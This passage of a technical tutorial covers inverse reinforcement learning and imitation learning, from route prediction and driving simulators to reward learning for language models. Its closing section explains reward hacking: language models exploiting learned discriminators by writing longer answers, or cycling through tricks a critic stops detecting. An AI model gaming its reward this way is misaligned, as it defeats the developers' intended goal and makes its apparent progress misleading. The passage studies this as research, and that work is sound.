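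*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* builds on this for a road network with 200 million states. Its algorithm calculates soft-optimal choices for the first $H$ steps of a trip and uses the best route from Dijkstra's algorithm for the rest. With $H=0$ it reduces to maximum margin planning, with $H=1$ to the Boltzmann model, and with unlimited $H$ to maximum entropy fitting. The most accurate setting was $H=10$, which also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy fitting. The paper suggests that drivers may weigh many options nearby and approximate the rest of the trip, but it didn't test this.

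The 16–24% improvement in route quality is a relative increase in the share of trips where the predicted route exactly matches the one taken. For driving worldwide, that share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a gain of 15.9%. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which had data only in some regions, the gain was 24.1%.

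Most of the improvement came from giving the reward more parameters, not from the new algorithm. In nine test cities, the algorithm matched 45.5% of driving routes with a linear reward and 50.3% with a reward that used a neural network and a separate parameter for every road segment. With that larger reward, maximum entropy fitting reached 50.1% and the Boltzmann model 49.9%. The planner's contribution was to make such a large reward practical to fit, though the final model still took 1.4 GPU-years to train. Merging stretches of road that offer no choice and splitting the most complicated junctions made training 2.7 times as fast.

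Some of the fitted parameters correct errors in the map and have little to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which offset the error.

With a planner, using the finished reward also takes little computation. Google can calculate the reward of every segment once, store it and answer each request with an ordinary route search. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route.

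### Choosing an inner loop

Ren and colleagues base their advice mainly on how much access the learner has to the environment. The table extends this advice to planners, pessimistic training and learners that can't copy the demonstrator.

| Situation | Inner loop to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics and a fast planner | The planner, with some randomness in the demonstrator's choices | Errors in the map or model end up in the reward |
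| A simulator that can start from any state | FILTER, with demonstrations in the buffer | Early mistakes that resets hide |
| No resets, but dynamics that are easy to learn | HyPER, with resets inside the learned model | The policy exploits errors in the model |
| No resets, and dynamics that are hard to learn | Demonstrations in the buffer, then pessimistic training if the learner still gets lost | Results depend on the offline algorithm |
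| A learner with a different body or different senses | Starts from states the learner can reach | Suitable starting states may be hard to find |

A learned model is especially useful when several tasks, such as a home robot's jobs in one kitchen, share the same dynamics, because the learner can reuse it for each new reward.

For short tasks, or tasks that give feedback along the way, the ordinary loop may be enough. Five left-or-right choices, for example, give only 32 possible paths. You can judge how hard exploration is by training once on a fitted reward from the usual start and recording how far the learner gets along the demonstrated trajectories. If it never reaches the later states, more training on the same reward probably won't help, and resets or pessimism are worth the added effort. Swamy and colleagues recommend resetting more often when exploration is harder.

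A long horizon is a reason to finish training with fewer resets, because an early mistake has more time to do damage. The final evaluation should always begin from the task's normal starting states, because a learner that falls off a cliff in one out of ten episodes from those states looks almost perfect when it starts anywhere else.

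## When the policy alone is enough

Someone who wants a robot to load dishes as well as its owner doesn't need the reward once the robot can do it. Abbeel and Ng showed that to perform as well as the demonstrator, a learner only has to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, whatever weights the true reward gives those features.

### Matching features

Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the feature expectations of a policy and $\mu_D$ for the demonstrator's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights $w^*$, a policy's return is $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Suppose the weights have length at most 1 and the learner's feature expectations lie within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. Then

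$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_D| = |w^* \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_D)|$$
$$\le \|w^*\|_2\, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_D\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The bound is proportional to the norm of $w^*$ and doesn't depend on its direction. The walker's maximum entropy weights, −2.08 on length and −4.16 on mud, have norm 4.65, so a gap of 0.01 in the feature averages reduces the reward by at most 0.047 per trip.

The bound also means that a learner that matches the walker can't do much better than the walker, even though always taking route B would earn 0.42 more per trip under those weights.

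Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise train an optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The final list might not contain a single policy that matches the demonstrator. An engineer can inspect the list and pick one, or the learner can draw a policy at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities chosen to bring the average features as close as possible to $\mu_D$.

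On the walker's field, the result depends on the first policy in an instructive way.

| First policy | First weights (length, mud) | Route added | Second weights | Route added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (0, 1) | A | (0.71, 0.71) | C |
| Always A | (0.74, −0.67) | C | (−0.45, −0.89) | B |

Both runs stop with all three routes on the list, and the only mixture that matches the walker's averages uses them 10%, 80% and 10% of the time. The policy is therefore the same, but the last weights in the first run describe someone who likes mud and long walks, while those in the second describe someone who dislikes both. The weights in each round only indicate how the current list still fails to match the walker's averages. Abbeel and Ng wrote that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

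They also proved that enough demonstrations make the match reliable. With $k$ features, each between 0 and 1, it suffices to record

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The number of states doesn't appear. For 15 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 19,000 trajectories. That is far more than the method seems to need in practice.

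In their driving experiment, the learner had one two-minute trajectory for each of five driving styles. One of the two researchers demonstrated the styles in a highway simulator, driving a car that was faster than all the others. The 15 features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds for each style, the researchers chose a policy by inspection.

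| Style | Time in collision, demonstrated | Time in collision, learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Drive off-road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The learned policy also recognisably reproduced the fifth style, keeping to the right lane but leaving the road to avoid cars. The drivers in the last two rows of the table both spent 6% of the time in collision, but the learned weight on collisions is large for the one who aimed at other cars and close to zero for the one who ignored them. The theory doesn't guarantee weights this sensible. Abbeel and Ng couldn't score the policies, because nobody had written down a true reward for any of the styles, and the match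 was sometimes loose. For example, the driver who hit as many cars as possible spent 47% of the time in the right lane, while the learned policy spent 58%.

### Cloning and compounding error

Standard behavioural cloning picks the policy that gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability, by minimising the log loss $-\sum \log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded states. It needs no access to the environment and no further help from the person.

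Its classic weakness is compounding error. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, each step can cost at most 1, and a cloned policy chooses the wrong action in 1% of the states along the demonstrator's trajectories. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two bounds on the extra cost over $T$ steps with error rate $\varepsilon$:

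$$T^2\varepsilon = 100 \qquad\text{and}\qquad u\,T\varepsilon = 1 \;\text{ if } u = 1.$$

The first bound applies to cloning, but it is uninformative here because 100 is also the maximum possible loss. A policy with an average error of exactly 1% can still lose all 100 if it always errs at the first step and nowhere else on the demonstrator's path, and that first mistake is irreversible. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly, at 1% per step, and each is still irreversible, the average loss is 37.

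The second bound applies to a policy whose error rate is 1% in the states it reaches itself. $u$ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when a driver drifts towards the kerb and can steer back, but it can be as large as $T$ when the driver goes off a cliff, in which case the second bound is no better than the first.

### Asking the person about the learner's own states

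To get a low error rate in its own states, the learner needs to know what the demonstrator would do there. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects that information directly:

1. Clone the demonstrator from an initial set of demonstrations.
2. Run the cloned policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those states.
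4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the demonstrator can also take some of the actions, so a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states a better one would never visit. After the last round, the learner keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for each game image. A policy trained only on the person's own laps kept falling off the track, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. The kart never fell off after 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round.

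In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy cloned from it often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position missing from the demonstrations. DAgger's data soon contained many such positions, each labelled with how to get unstuck.

The method is demanding for the person, who has to keep giving answers for situations that someone else's driving produced. It also requires running imperfect policies in the environment, which is harmless when a game puts the kart back on the track but much riskier with a real car.

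### A revised picture of cloning

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it is often too pessimistic. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, log-loss cloning from $n$ trajectories satisfies

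$$J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8G\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is expected return, $\pi_D$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy, $G$ is the largest possible return and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The number of steps appears only through $G$. If every step can earn up to 1, doubling the length of the task doubles the number of trajectories needed, whereas the older analysis gave a fourfold increase. If the only reward is 1 for finishing, the number of trajectories needed does not depend on the length.

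The proof counts trajectories that contain any mistake, rather than individual mistakes. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the demonstrator take the same actions and reach the same states. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore the same along the learner's trajectories as along the demonstrator's, and the loss is at most $G$ times that chance. If the learner has an independent 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 63%, so the bound is consistent with the loss of 37 calculated above.

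The earlier calculation still holds for a policy with a given error rate. The flaw was to combine the highest error rate that training can leave with the most damage that mistakes can do, since the two can't occur together. Training can leave a high error rate per step if the mistakes cluster in a few trajectories, but then most trajectories contain none. Mistakes do the most damage when they are spread out, one per trajectory, and in that case $n$ trajectories are enough to make the error rate per step much lower.

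The result has conditions, and human demonstrators often violate them:

- **The candidate policies must include the demonstrator's.** If they don't, and training simply minimises the share of wrong actions, the error that remains can again cost up to $GT$ times its size. The kart's controller was a linear function of a shrunken image, which can hardly reproduce a human driver exactly. This may be why further laps didn't help it.
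- **The policy must use the same parameters at every step.** With a separate policy for each step, there is $T$ times as much to learn and the quadratic growth comes back. DAgger still helps there, because its bound replaces $G$ with the cost of a single mistake.
- **The demonstrator must not act at random.** Otherwise the loss falls only with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories, and in the worst case the number needed again grows with the square of the length. The growth is linear if no single action makes much difference to the return.

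Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps and rewards scaled so that the demonstrator's return stayed at 1. Longer episodes didn't increase the loss, and in the Atari game they slightly reduced it. On a bracket-completion task the loss did grow with length, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex policy. All the demonstrators were neural networks with the same architecture as the learners, which guaranteed the first condition. The tests therefore don't show how well the theory describes people.

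They also prove that no method, even one that can query the demonstrator, improves on log-loss cloning for every set of candidate policies. Querying can still help a great deal in some cases. In one two-step example, the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a wrong first action is easy to correct at the second step. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it, learn the correction and match the demonstrator's return after a handful of episodes.

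### Generative adversarial imitation learning

When the learner can practise but has nobody to answer its questions, it can find out for itself which actions lead back to the demonstrator's behaviour. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why researchers using inverse reinforcement learning go to the effort of fitting a reward when they often judge it by the policy it produces.

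"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" first works out which policy results from fitting a reward by maximum causal entropy and then training on it. If the reward can be any function, the result is exactly the policy whose occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each state–action pair, with later visits discounted. The reward for each pair acts as a multiplier on the constraint that the policy visit that pair as often as the demonstrator does, just as the feature weights acted as multipliers in maximum entropy fitting.

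Exact matching is a bad target when the record is finite, because it forbids every action that the demonstrations happen to leave out. Adding a penalty on the reward relaxes this requirement, and each choice of penalty corresponds to a different way of measuring the distance between two occupancy measures. Restricting the reward to weighted sums of features recovers Abbeel and Ng's method, which can be too coarse. For example, if length were the only feature, a learner that split its trips between routes A and C would match the walker's average of 3 without ever taking B.

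Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. To estimate it, they train a discriminator $D$ of the kind that AIRL later used, and the method, GAIL, solves

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\lambda$ weights the entropy bonus. Each round updates the discriminator and then takes one cautious policy step on the reward $-\log(1-D)$.

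If the walker's imitator begins by choosing routes uniformly, the best discriminator gives B a probability of $0.8/(0.8+0.33) \approx 0.71$ and the other two routes 0.23 each, so the rewards are 1.22 for B and 0.26 for A and C. The policy shifts towards B. Once it matches the walker, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every route, and the reward is 0.69 everywhere and no longer contains any information about the walker's preferences.

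On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest task, running with a simulated humanoid, cloning never got above 60%, while GAIL matched the demonstrator with every data set. Methods based on weighted features did worse than random actions on the four-legged ant. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a simulated arm.

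GAIL needs few demonstrations but many environment steps. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, it took about as many steps as they had used to train the demonstrators on the true reward. They suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce that number.

### One function for both policy and reward

Adversarial training can be unstable, as the oscillating walker showed. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the contest by learning only a soft Q-function, which determines both the soft-optimal policy and a reward,

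$$r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'),$$

where $V$ is the soft value, so a single set of parameters replaces the two players. The search over $Q$ is also concave, at least before a neural network represents it, so there is one best answer.

The version that uses only recorded data is easy to compare with cloning. Since $Q(s,a) - V(s) = \log\pi(a \mid s)$, its objective, with a squared penalty on the reward, amounts to

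$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\Big[\log\pi(a \mid s) - \tfrac{1}{4\alpha}\, r(s,a)^2\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how weak the penalty is. The first term on its own is log-loss cloning. It leaves $Q$ free to move up or down by any amount in each state, which is the potential shaping that demonstrations can't rule out. The penalty settles these amounts by preferring small rewards, and because $r$ contains the value of the next state, it ties each state to the one that followed it in the record. In this way the learner picks up some information about the dynamics without any practice.

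Garg and colleagues report that this version matched the demonstrator from a single trajectory on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and nearly matched it on balancing a pole. A second version also trains in the environment. With one demonstration of the humanoid task, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL. On a one-legged hopper, the recovered rewards correlated at 0.99 with the true ones.

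The rewards still depend on the dynamics, which Garg and colleagues list as a limitation, and they suggest fitting a separate reward model afterwards.

| Method | Access to the environment | Person on hand during training | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | None | No | A policy |
| IQ-Learn, recorded data only | None | No | A policy and a reward tied to the dynamics |
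| IQ-Learn with practice | Yes | No | The same |
| GAIL | Yes, a great deal | No | A policy |
| Feature matching | Yes, or a model of it | No | A list of policies |
| DAgger | Yes | Yes | A policy and a larger set of labelled states |

Behavioral cloning has the fewest requirements, so it makes sense to try it first. If the cloned policy has low error on held-out demonstrations but still fails when run from the task's normal start, it is probably reaching states that the demonstrations don't cover. Letting it practice the task, or asking a person what to do in those states, would then help more than collecting more demonstrations of the same kind.

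### Reward class or policy class

IQ-Learn's objective suggests that cloning and reward fitting are closer than they look. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the connection exact for soft-optimal policies with an entropy weight $\sigma$. They compare two ways to fit a reward. Maximum likelihood chooses the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the recorded actions most probable. The min-max method, which underlies both maximum causal entropy and GAIL, chooses the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best achievable score. For any trajectory $\zeta$ with return $R(\zeta)$, the two losses differ only by luck:

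$$J^*(r) - R(\zeta) + \text{luck}(\zeta) = -\sigma\sum_t \log\pi_r(a_t \mid s_t).$$

$J^*(r)$ is the highest achievable sum of return and entropy bonus, $\pi_r$ is the soft-optimal policy for $r$, and luck is the amount by which the states that came up were better than expected.

For the driver choosing between the main road (−4) and the drawbridge shortcut (−2 or −14), $J^*$ is −3.98 with $\sigma = 1$. If the driver takes the shortcut and the bridge is down, the min-max loss is −1.98 and the luck is 6. If the bridge is up, the min-max loss is 10.02 and the luck is −6. The likelihood loss is 4.02 in both cases because it depends only on the driver's choice.

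Maximum likelihood and the min-max method agree given unlimited data, because luck averages to zero. They also agree on any data set if each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random and the data are finite, they can give different rewards, and neither is clearly better. The likelihood is unaffected by luck but can have several local optima, while the min-max problem is convex when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute when outcomes are random.

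Conversely, cloning with a class of policies is the same as min-max fitting with the rewards $\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)$, even on a finite, unrepresentative set of demonstrations. These rewards are just the policy in another form, so cloning is in effect inverse reinforcement learning that doesn't try to separate what the person wants from how actions change the state.

Both approaches learn at the same rate. If the reward has $d$ weights, outcomes are deterministic and the model class can describe the demonstrator, the expected gap in average log probability between the true and fitted models approaches $d/2n$ as the number of trajectories $n$ grows. With the walker's two weights and 100 trips, that is about 0.01 per trip. No estimator can achieve a faster rate than $d/n$ for the suitably scaled squared error in the weights. Foster and colleagues had already proved that cloning achieves a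 $d/n$ rate when the policies have $d$ parameters.

The choice therefore depends on which description is shorter. Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prefer a reward if a few weights describe the demonstrator but the policy is hard to write down directly. They prefer cloning if a simple policy describes the demonstrator and no reward in the class would produce it. Pittsburgh's taxi drivers fit the first case. A doctor who gives treatment A whenever blood pressure falls below a threshold could fit the second. For the walker, the two descriptions are equally long, since three routes leave two free probabilities and the reward has two weights.

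Abbeel and Ng's grid-world test fits this rule. On a grid of 16,384 cells with one reward weight for each of 64 regions, their method needed far fewer trajectories than methods that copied actions. One of those methods copied the demonstrator in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere, which is a weak form of cloning. Two others used one rule per region and never matched Abbeel and Ng's method, because no such rule could express the demonstrator's policy.

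Learning a reward has another advantage. If the true reward belongs to the class the learner considers, the min-max method limits the loss in return directly, without requiring the learner to reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution of trajectories. A taxi program could take different streets from the drivers and lose almost no return, provided its averages of the 22 features stayed close to theirs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results are purely theoretical, so how much this helps in practice remains to be tested.

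### When the reward is needed after all

Every guarantee so far assumes that the learner will act in the same environment as the demonstrator. Suppose the mud on the walker's field dries. Route A is still the shortest, and its only drawback is gone.

| Route | Walker's habit on the muddy field | Fitted reward, dry field | Cloned policy, dry field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 88% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 11% | 80% |
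| C | 10% | 1% | 10% |

The middle column comes from setting mud to zero and keeping the weight of −2.08 on length. A policy that stores one probability per route can't adjust, and neither can one trained with GAIL, whose final reward is the same for every route.

The form of the model matters more here than the name of the method. A cloned policy that scored each route by its length and mud would have the same two weights and would also predict 88%. This works because the walker makes only one choice. In a city, the value of a turn depends on all the roads beyond it, so predicting routes after a bridge closes requires a planner and a reward. The same is true when a robot with a different body takes over the task, or when the goal is to do better than the demonstrator. Even then, an engineer should check that the reward is worth keeping, since AIRL's reward had no advantage over its policy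 in Szot and colleagues' reaching test.

The 88% is also only a prediction. A was the only muddy route, so the learner can't tell from the walker's trips whether the walker dislikes mud or something else about A, such as a dog that lives beside it. If the dog is the reason, the walker will keep taking B, and the cloned policy will have been right by accident. Ten trips on a dry day would usually settle the question, since the learned reward predicts about nine trips on A and the cloned policy predicts about one. The reward is useful before anyone has recorded those trips, because afterwards the learner could simply clone the walker again.

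## Learning rewards from written demonstrations in language models

Developers usually use behavioural cloning to teach a language model to answer questions. In this method, called supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good answers written by people or stronger models and train the model to reproduce those answers. Researchers have also tried to learn a reward from the same answers and use that reward to train the model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys this work.

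### Text as a Markov decision process

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes writing as a sequence of choices. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The language model is the policy, because it gives a probability for every possible next token. A finished answer is a trajectory. The dynamics are deterministic, since choosing a token only adds it to the end of the text.

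Each action adds a known token to the text, so the learner knows the dynamics exactly, which is rare in robotics. But two texts that differ at one token stay different whatever tokens are added, so the states form a tree. The learner therefore can't save computation as a route planner does, by reusing results where different paths reach the same state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible answers of 20 tokens.

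In these terms, supervised fine-tuning is log-loss cloning.

Most reward models for language models are trained on human comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward can also be learned without comparisons, from demonstrations that people wrote, but this data doesn't include which of the model's own answers those people would prefer.

### What a reward can add

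Under deterministic dynamics, maximum likelihood and min-max inverse reinforcement learning agree on any data set, so it isn't obvious why anyone should take the longer route. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, give a case where the extra work cancels completely. Let the reward of an answer $y$ be its log probability under the policy. The reward gradient is then the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the demonstrations minus its average over the model's own answers. The second average is

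$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Only the gradient of supervised fine-tuning remains. Generating answers has used up computing time and added noise.

Learning a reward can help only if it narrows the search for a policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as supervised fine-tuning with the added constraint that the policy be optimal under some reward. This constraint excludes many policies if the reward must be simple, but none if it can be any function, because every policy is soft-optimal when its own log probabilities are the reward.

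Swamy and colleagues looked for this effect in models that summarise Reddit posts. They used human comparisons, though they argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations. They trained one policy directly on the comparisons. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and trained the policy on the best and worst. Both policies started from the same model and used the same optimiser. The policy trained using the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whatever fraction of the data they used.

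Nearly tripling the number of summarised posts barely changed the result, so more practice data didn't explain the gap. A reward model much smaller than the policy ranked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

The researchers then tried two ways of removing that difference. When the model wrote two-word summaries, the advantage of using a reward shrank to about one point. The advantage disappeared when they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a reference summary. A reward model for that score has to store the reference summaries, and anyone who has them can copy them. The result with the shared-word score is stronger evidence, because two-word summaries also leave little room for errors to compound, which could also explain the smaller advantage.

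*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) tests a deliberately simple reward learned from demonstrations. Each answer is described by eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the answer's length and the shares of several topics. A discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their products to tell demonstrated answers from the model's own, and its output becomes the reward. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, and another language model compared its answers with the original model's.

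| Training | Win rate, 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The learned reward did better than fine-tuning when data were scarce, as expected of a model with few parameters. With more data, it did worse than fine-tuning when used alone, presumably because eight numbers leave out much of what the full answers contain, but it still improved an already fine-tuned model. Training that fine-tuned model to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered its win rate to 73.8%, so matching the demonstrators' profile worked better than maximising the scores.

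A separate language model supplied the two scores, so the reward reflects both the demonstrations and whatever that model had learned about good answers.

### Practice and missing reasoning

Letting a language model practise generating its own text during training raised accuracy only a little in experiments by Wulfmeier and colleagues. Such practice might be expected to reduce compounding error, because a fine-tuned model has to continue its own text, not the demonstrator's. Wulfmeier and colleagues say the gain was small because a language model normally can't delete what it has written, whereas a robot that drifts off course can steer back.

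On maths and summarisation, a version of IQ-Learn trained only on recorded answers was slightly more accurate than behavioural cloning and produced more varied output. Adding the model's own answers to the training made the output more varied still but hardly affected accuracy. Generating those answers was slow. For the smallest model, it took 443 milliseconds per batch, compared with 196 for the training update.

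Practice matters more when a model reasons in writing before it answers. It can then note that an attempt has failed and try something else, which is a way to recover without deleting anything. Demonstrations often contain only final answers, so there is no reasoning to clone. The probability of a demonstrated answer $a$ to a question $q$ is a sum over every line of reasoning $z$ that might come before it:

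$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a,z \mid q).$$

Likelihood and inverse reinforcement learning may still agree in principle, but nobody can compute the likelihood because it has far too many terms to add up.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid the sum by fitting a reward to answers alone and letting reinforcement learning find reasoning that leads to good ones. Their training also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a reward $r$ and a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is

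$$\pi(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\,\exp\{r(a,q)/\beta\}}{Z(q)},$$

where $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 10% of the time, and that answer has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, its probability rises to 45%. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero. The reward gradient has the same form as before, divided by $\beta$.

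In RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic. The reward comes from the critic, which compares a demonstrated answer with one from the policy. After reasoning about them, it either picks the one it judges to be the demonstrator's or declares a tie. On the maths tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0.55 for a tie, so it should pick only when it is more than 55% sure. The policy receives 1 when the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

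Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, comparing it with supervised fine-tuning and, where possible, with reinforcement learning that used a program to check answers. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the solutions used as demonstrations. DeepMath contains about 103,000 maths problems with known answers. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 judged new poems against them.

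| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry wins against the original, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On DeepMath, fine-tuning the model on answers alone did not improve its performance. The best competing method without a checker rewarded reasoning that made the demonstrated answer more probable, and it reached 49.3%.

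RARO's results on Countdown depended on how much the model could write. With 256 tokens, it scored 33.1%, below fine-tuning, but with 4,096 it reached 61.3%, while fine-tuning stayed at 40.7%. The RARO model used the extra tokens to try combinations, mark them as too high or too low, and move on. Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with an answer checker, and RARO also needed more steps on Countdown.

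When the demonstrations do include reasoning, the advantage over cloning is less consistent. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adapts AIRL to this case and tests it on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On school maths problems with human-written solutions, the best version of the reward beat fine-tuning by 14 to 16 percentage points. On science and medical questions, where language models had written the demonstrations, the largest gain was 2.5 points, and one of the three models did worse on both sets than it did with fine-tuning.

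The method also treats the model's own reasoning as a good example whenever its final answer matches the demonstrator's. For a question with one right answer, this amounts to using an answer key. RARO is a stronger test of learning from demonstrations alone because its critic has to judge the answers itself.

### Reusing the reward to rank and check answers

Supervised fine-tuning produces only a policy, while a learned reward can also be used to choose among several answers to a new question. Cai and colleagues used the RARO critic to judge a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. On poetry, the win rate stayed at 25% with the same procedure.

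Using the AIRL-based reward to choose among 16 answers improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for a policy that had trained badly and got only 38.4% of school maths problems right on its own. The reward can also indicate where a solution goes wrong. When researchers inserted one error into each of a set of correct solutions, the largest drop in reward from one token to the next fell within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

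A discriminator that can recognise a demonstrator's answers may not be able to rank another model's answers. Wiliński and colleagues' discriminator separated GPT-5.1's answers well from those of another model. But when it chose among 16 answers by that other model, its choice beat a random one only 58.2% of the time. The 16 answers were often similar, which may partly explain the weak result.

Rewards from IQ-Learn are similarly uneven. Wulfmeier and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.64 between the learned reward and a standard measure of summary quality, but only 0.17 between the reward and whether a maths answer was right. The maths measure depends only on the final number, whereas the reward sums a score for every token.

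### When the policy exploits the reward

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises a substitute reward while degrading or bypassing the intended goal. A reward learned from demonstrations is vulnerable to this because a discriminator uses any difference it can detect between the demonstrations and the model's text, even one unrelated to quality.

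Suppose the demonstrators' answers average 200 words and the model's average 120. The discriminator will learn to favour length, and a policy trained on a frozen copy of it may end up writing 1,000-word answers. If developers refit the discriminator once the model averages 250 words, it will start to penalise length. This is the two-player loop again, and it is why most of these methods keep updating the reward during training. Wiliński and colleagues found that their own reward used length as a shortcut. Using few features did not prevent this, but it made the shortcut easier to spot, because the reward's formula shows how much length contributes.

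Refitting the critic on only the latest answers can also fail. Cai and colleagues saw the policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks, returning to an old one once the critic no longer detected it. They therefore drew half of the critic's training examples from a store of all past answers. Without the store, the critic's performance began to fluctuate widely after about 300 steps, and it ended up outputting ties. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the store reached 35.4% on DeepMath, compared with 41.3% for the full method and 35.7% for fine-tuning.

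In the AIRL-based experiments, the learned reward sometimes rose while accuracy did not, more often when the reward scored every token instead of only the last. On school maths, one model reached 85.8% accuracy with only the last token scored and 38.4% with every token scored. According to the paper, scoring every token multiplies the effect of the critic's mistakes. To keep the critic from relying on style, the researchers gave it demonstrations with deliberate errors as bad examples and the model's own matching answers as good ones. Only accuracy on separate questions revealed that the rising reward was misleading, so anyone training on a learned reward should track a measure of success not used in training.

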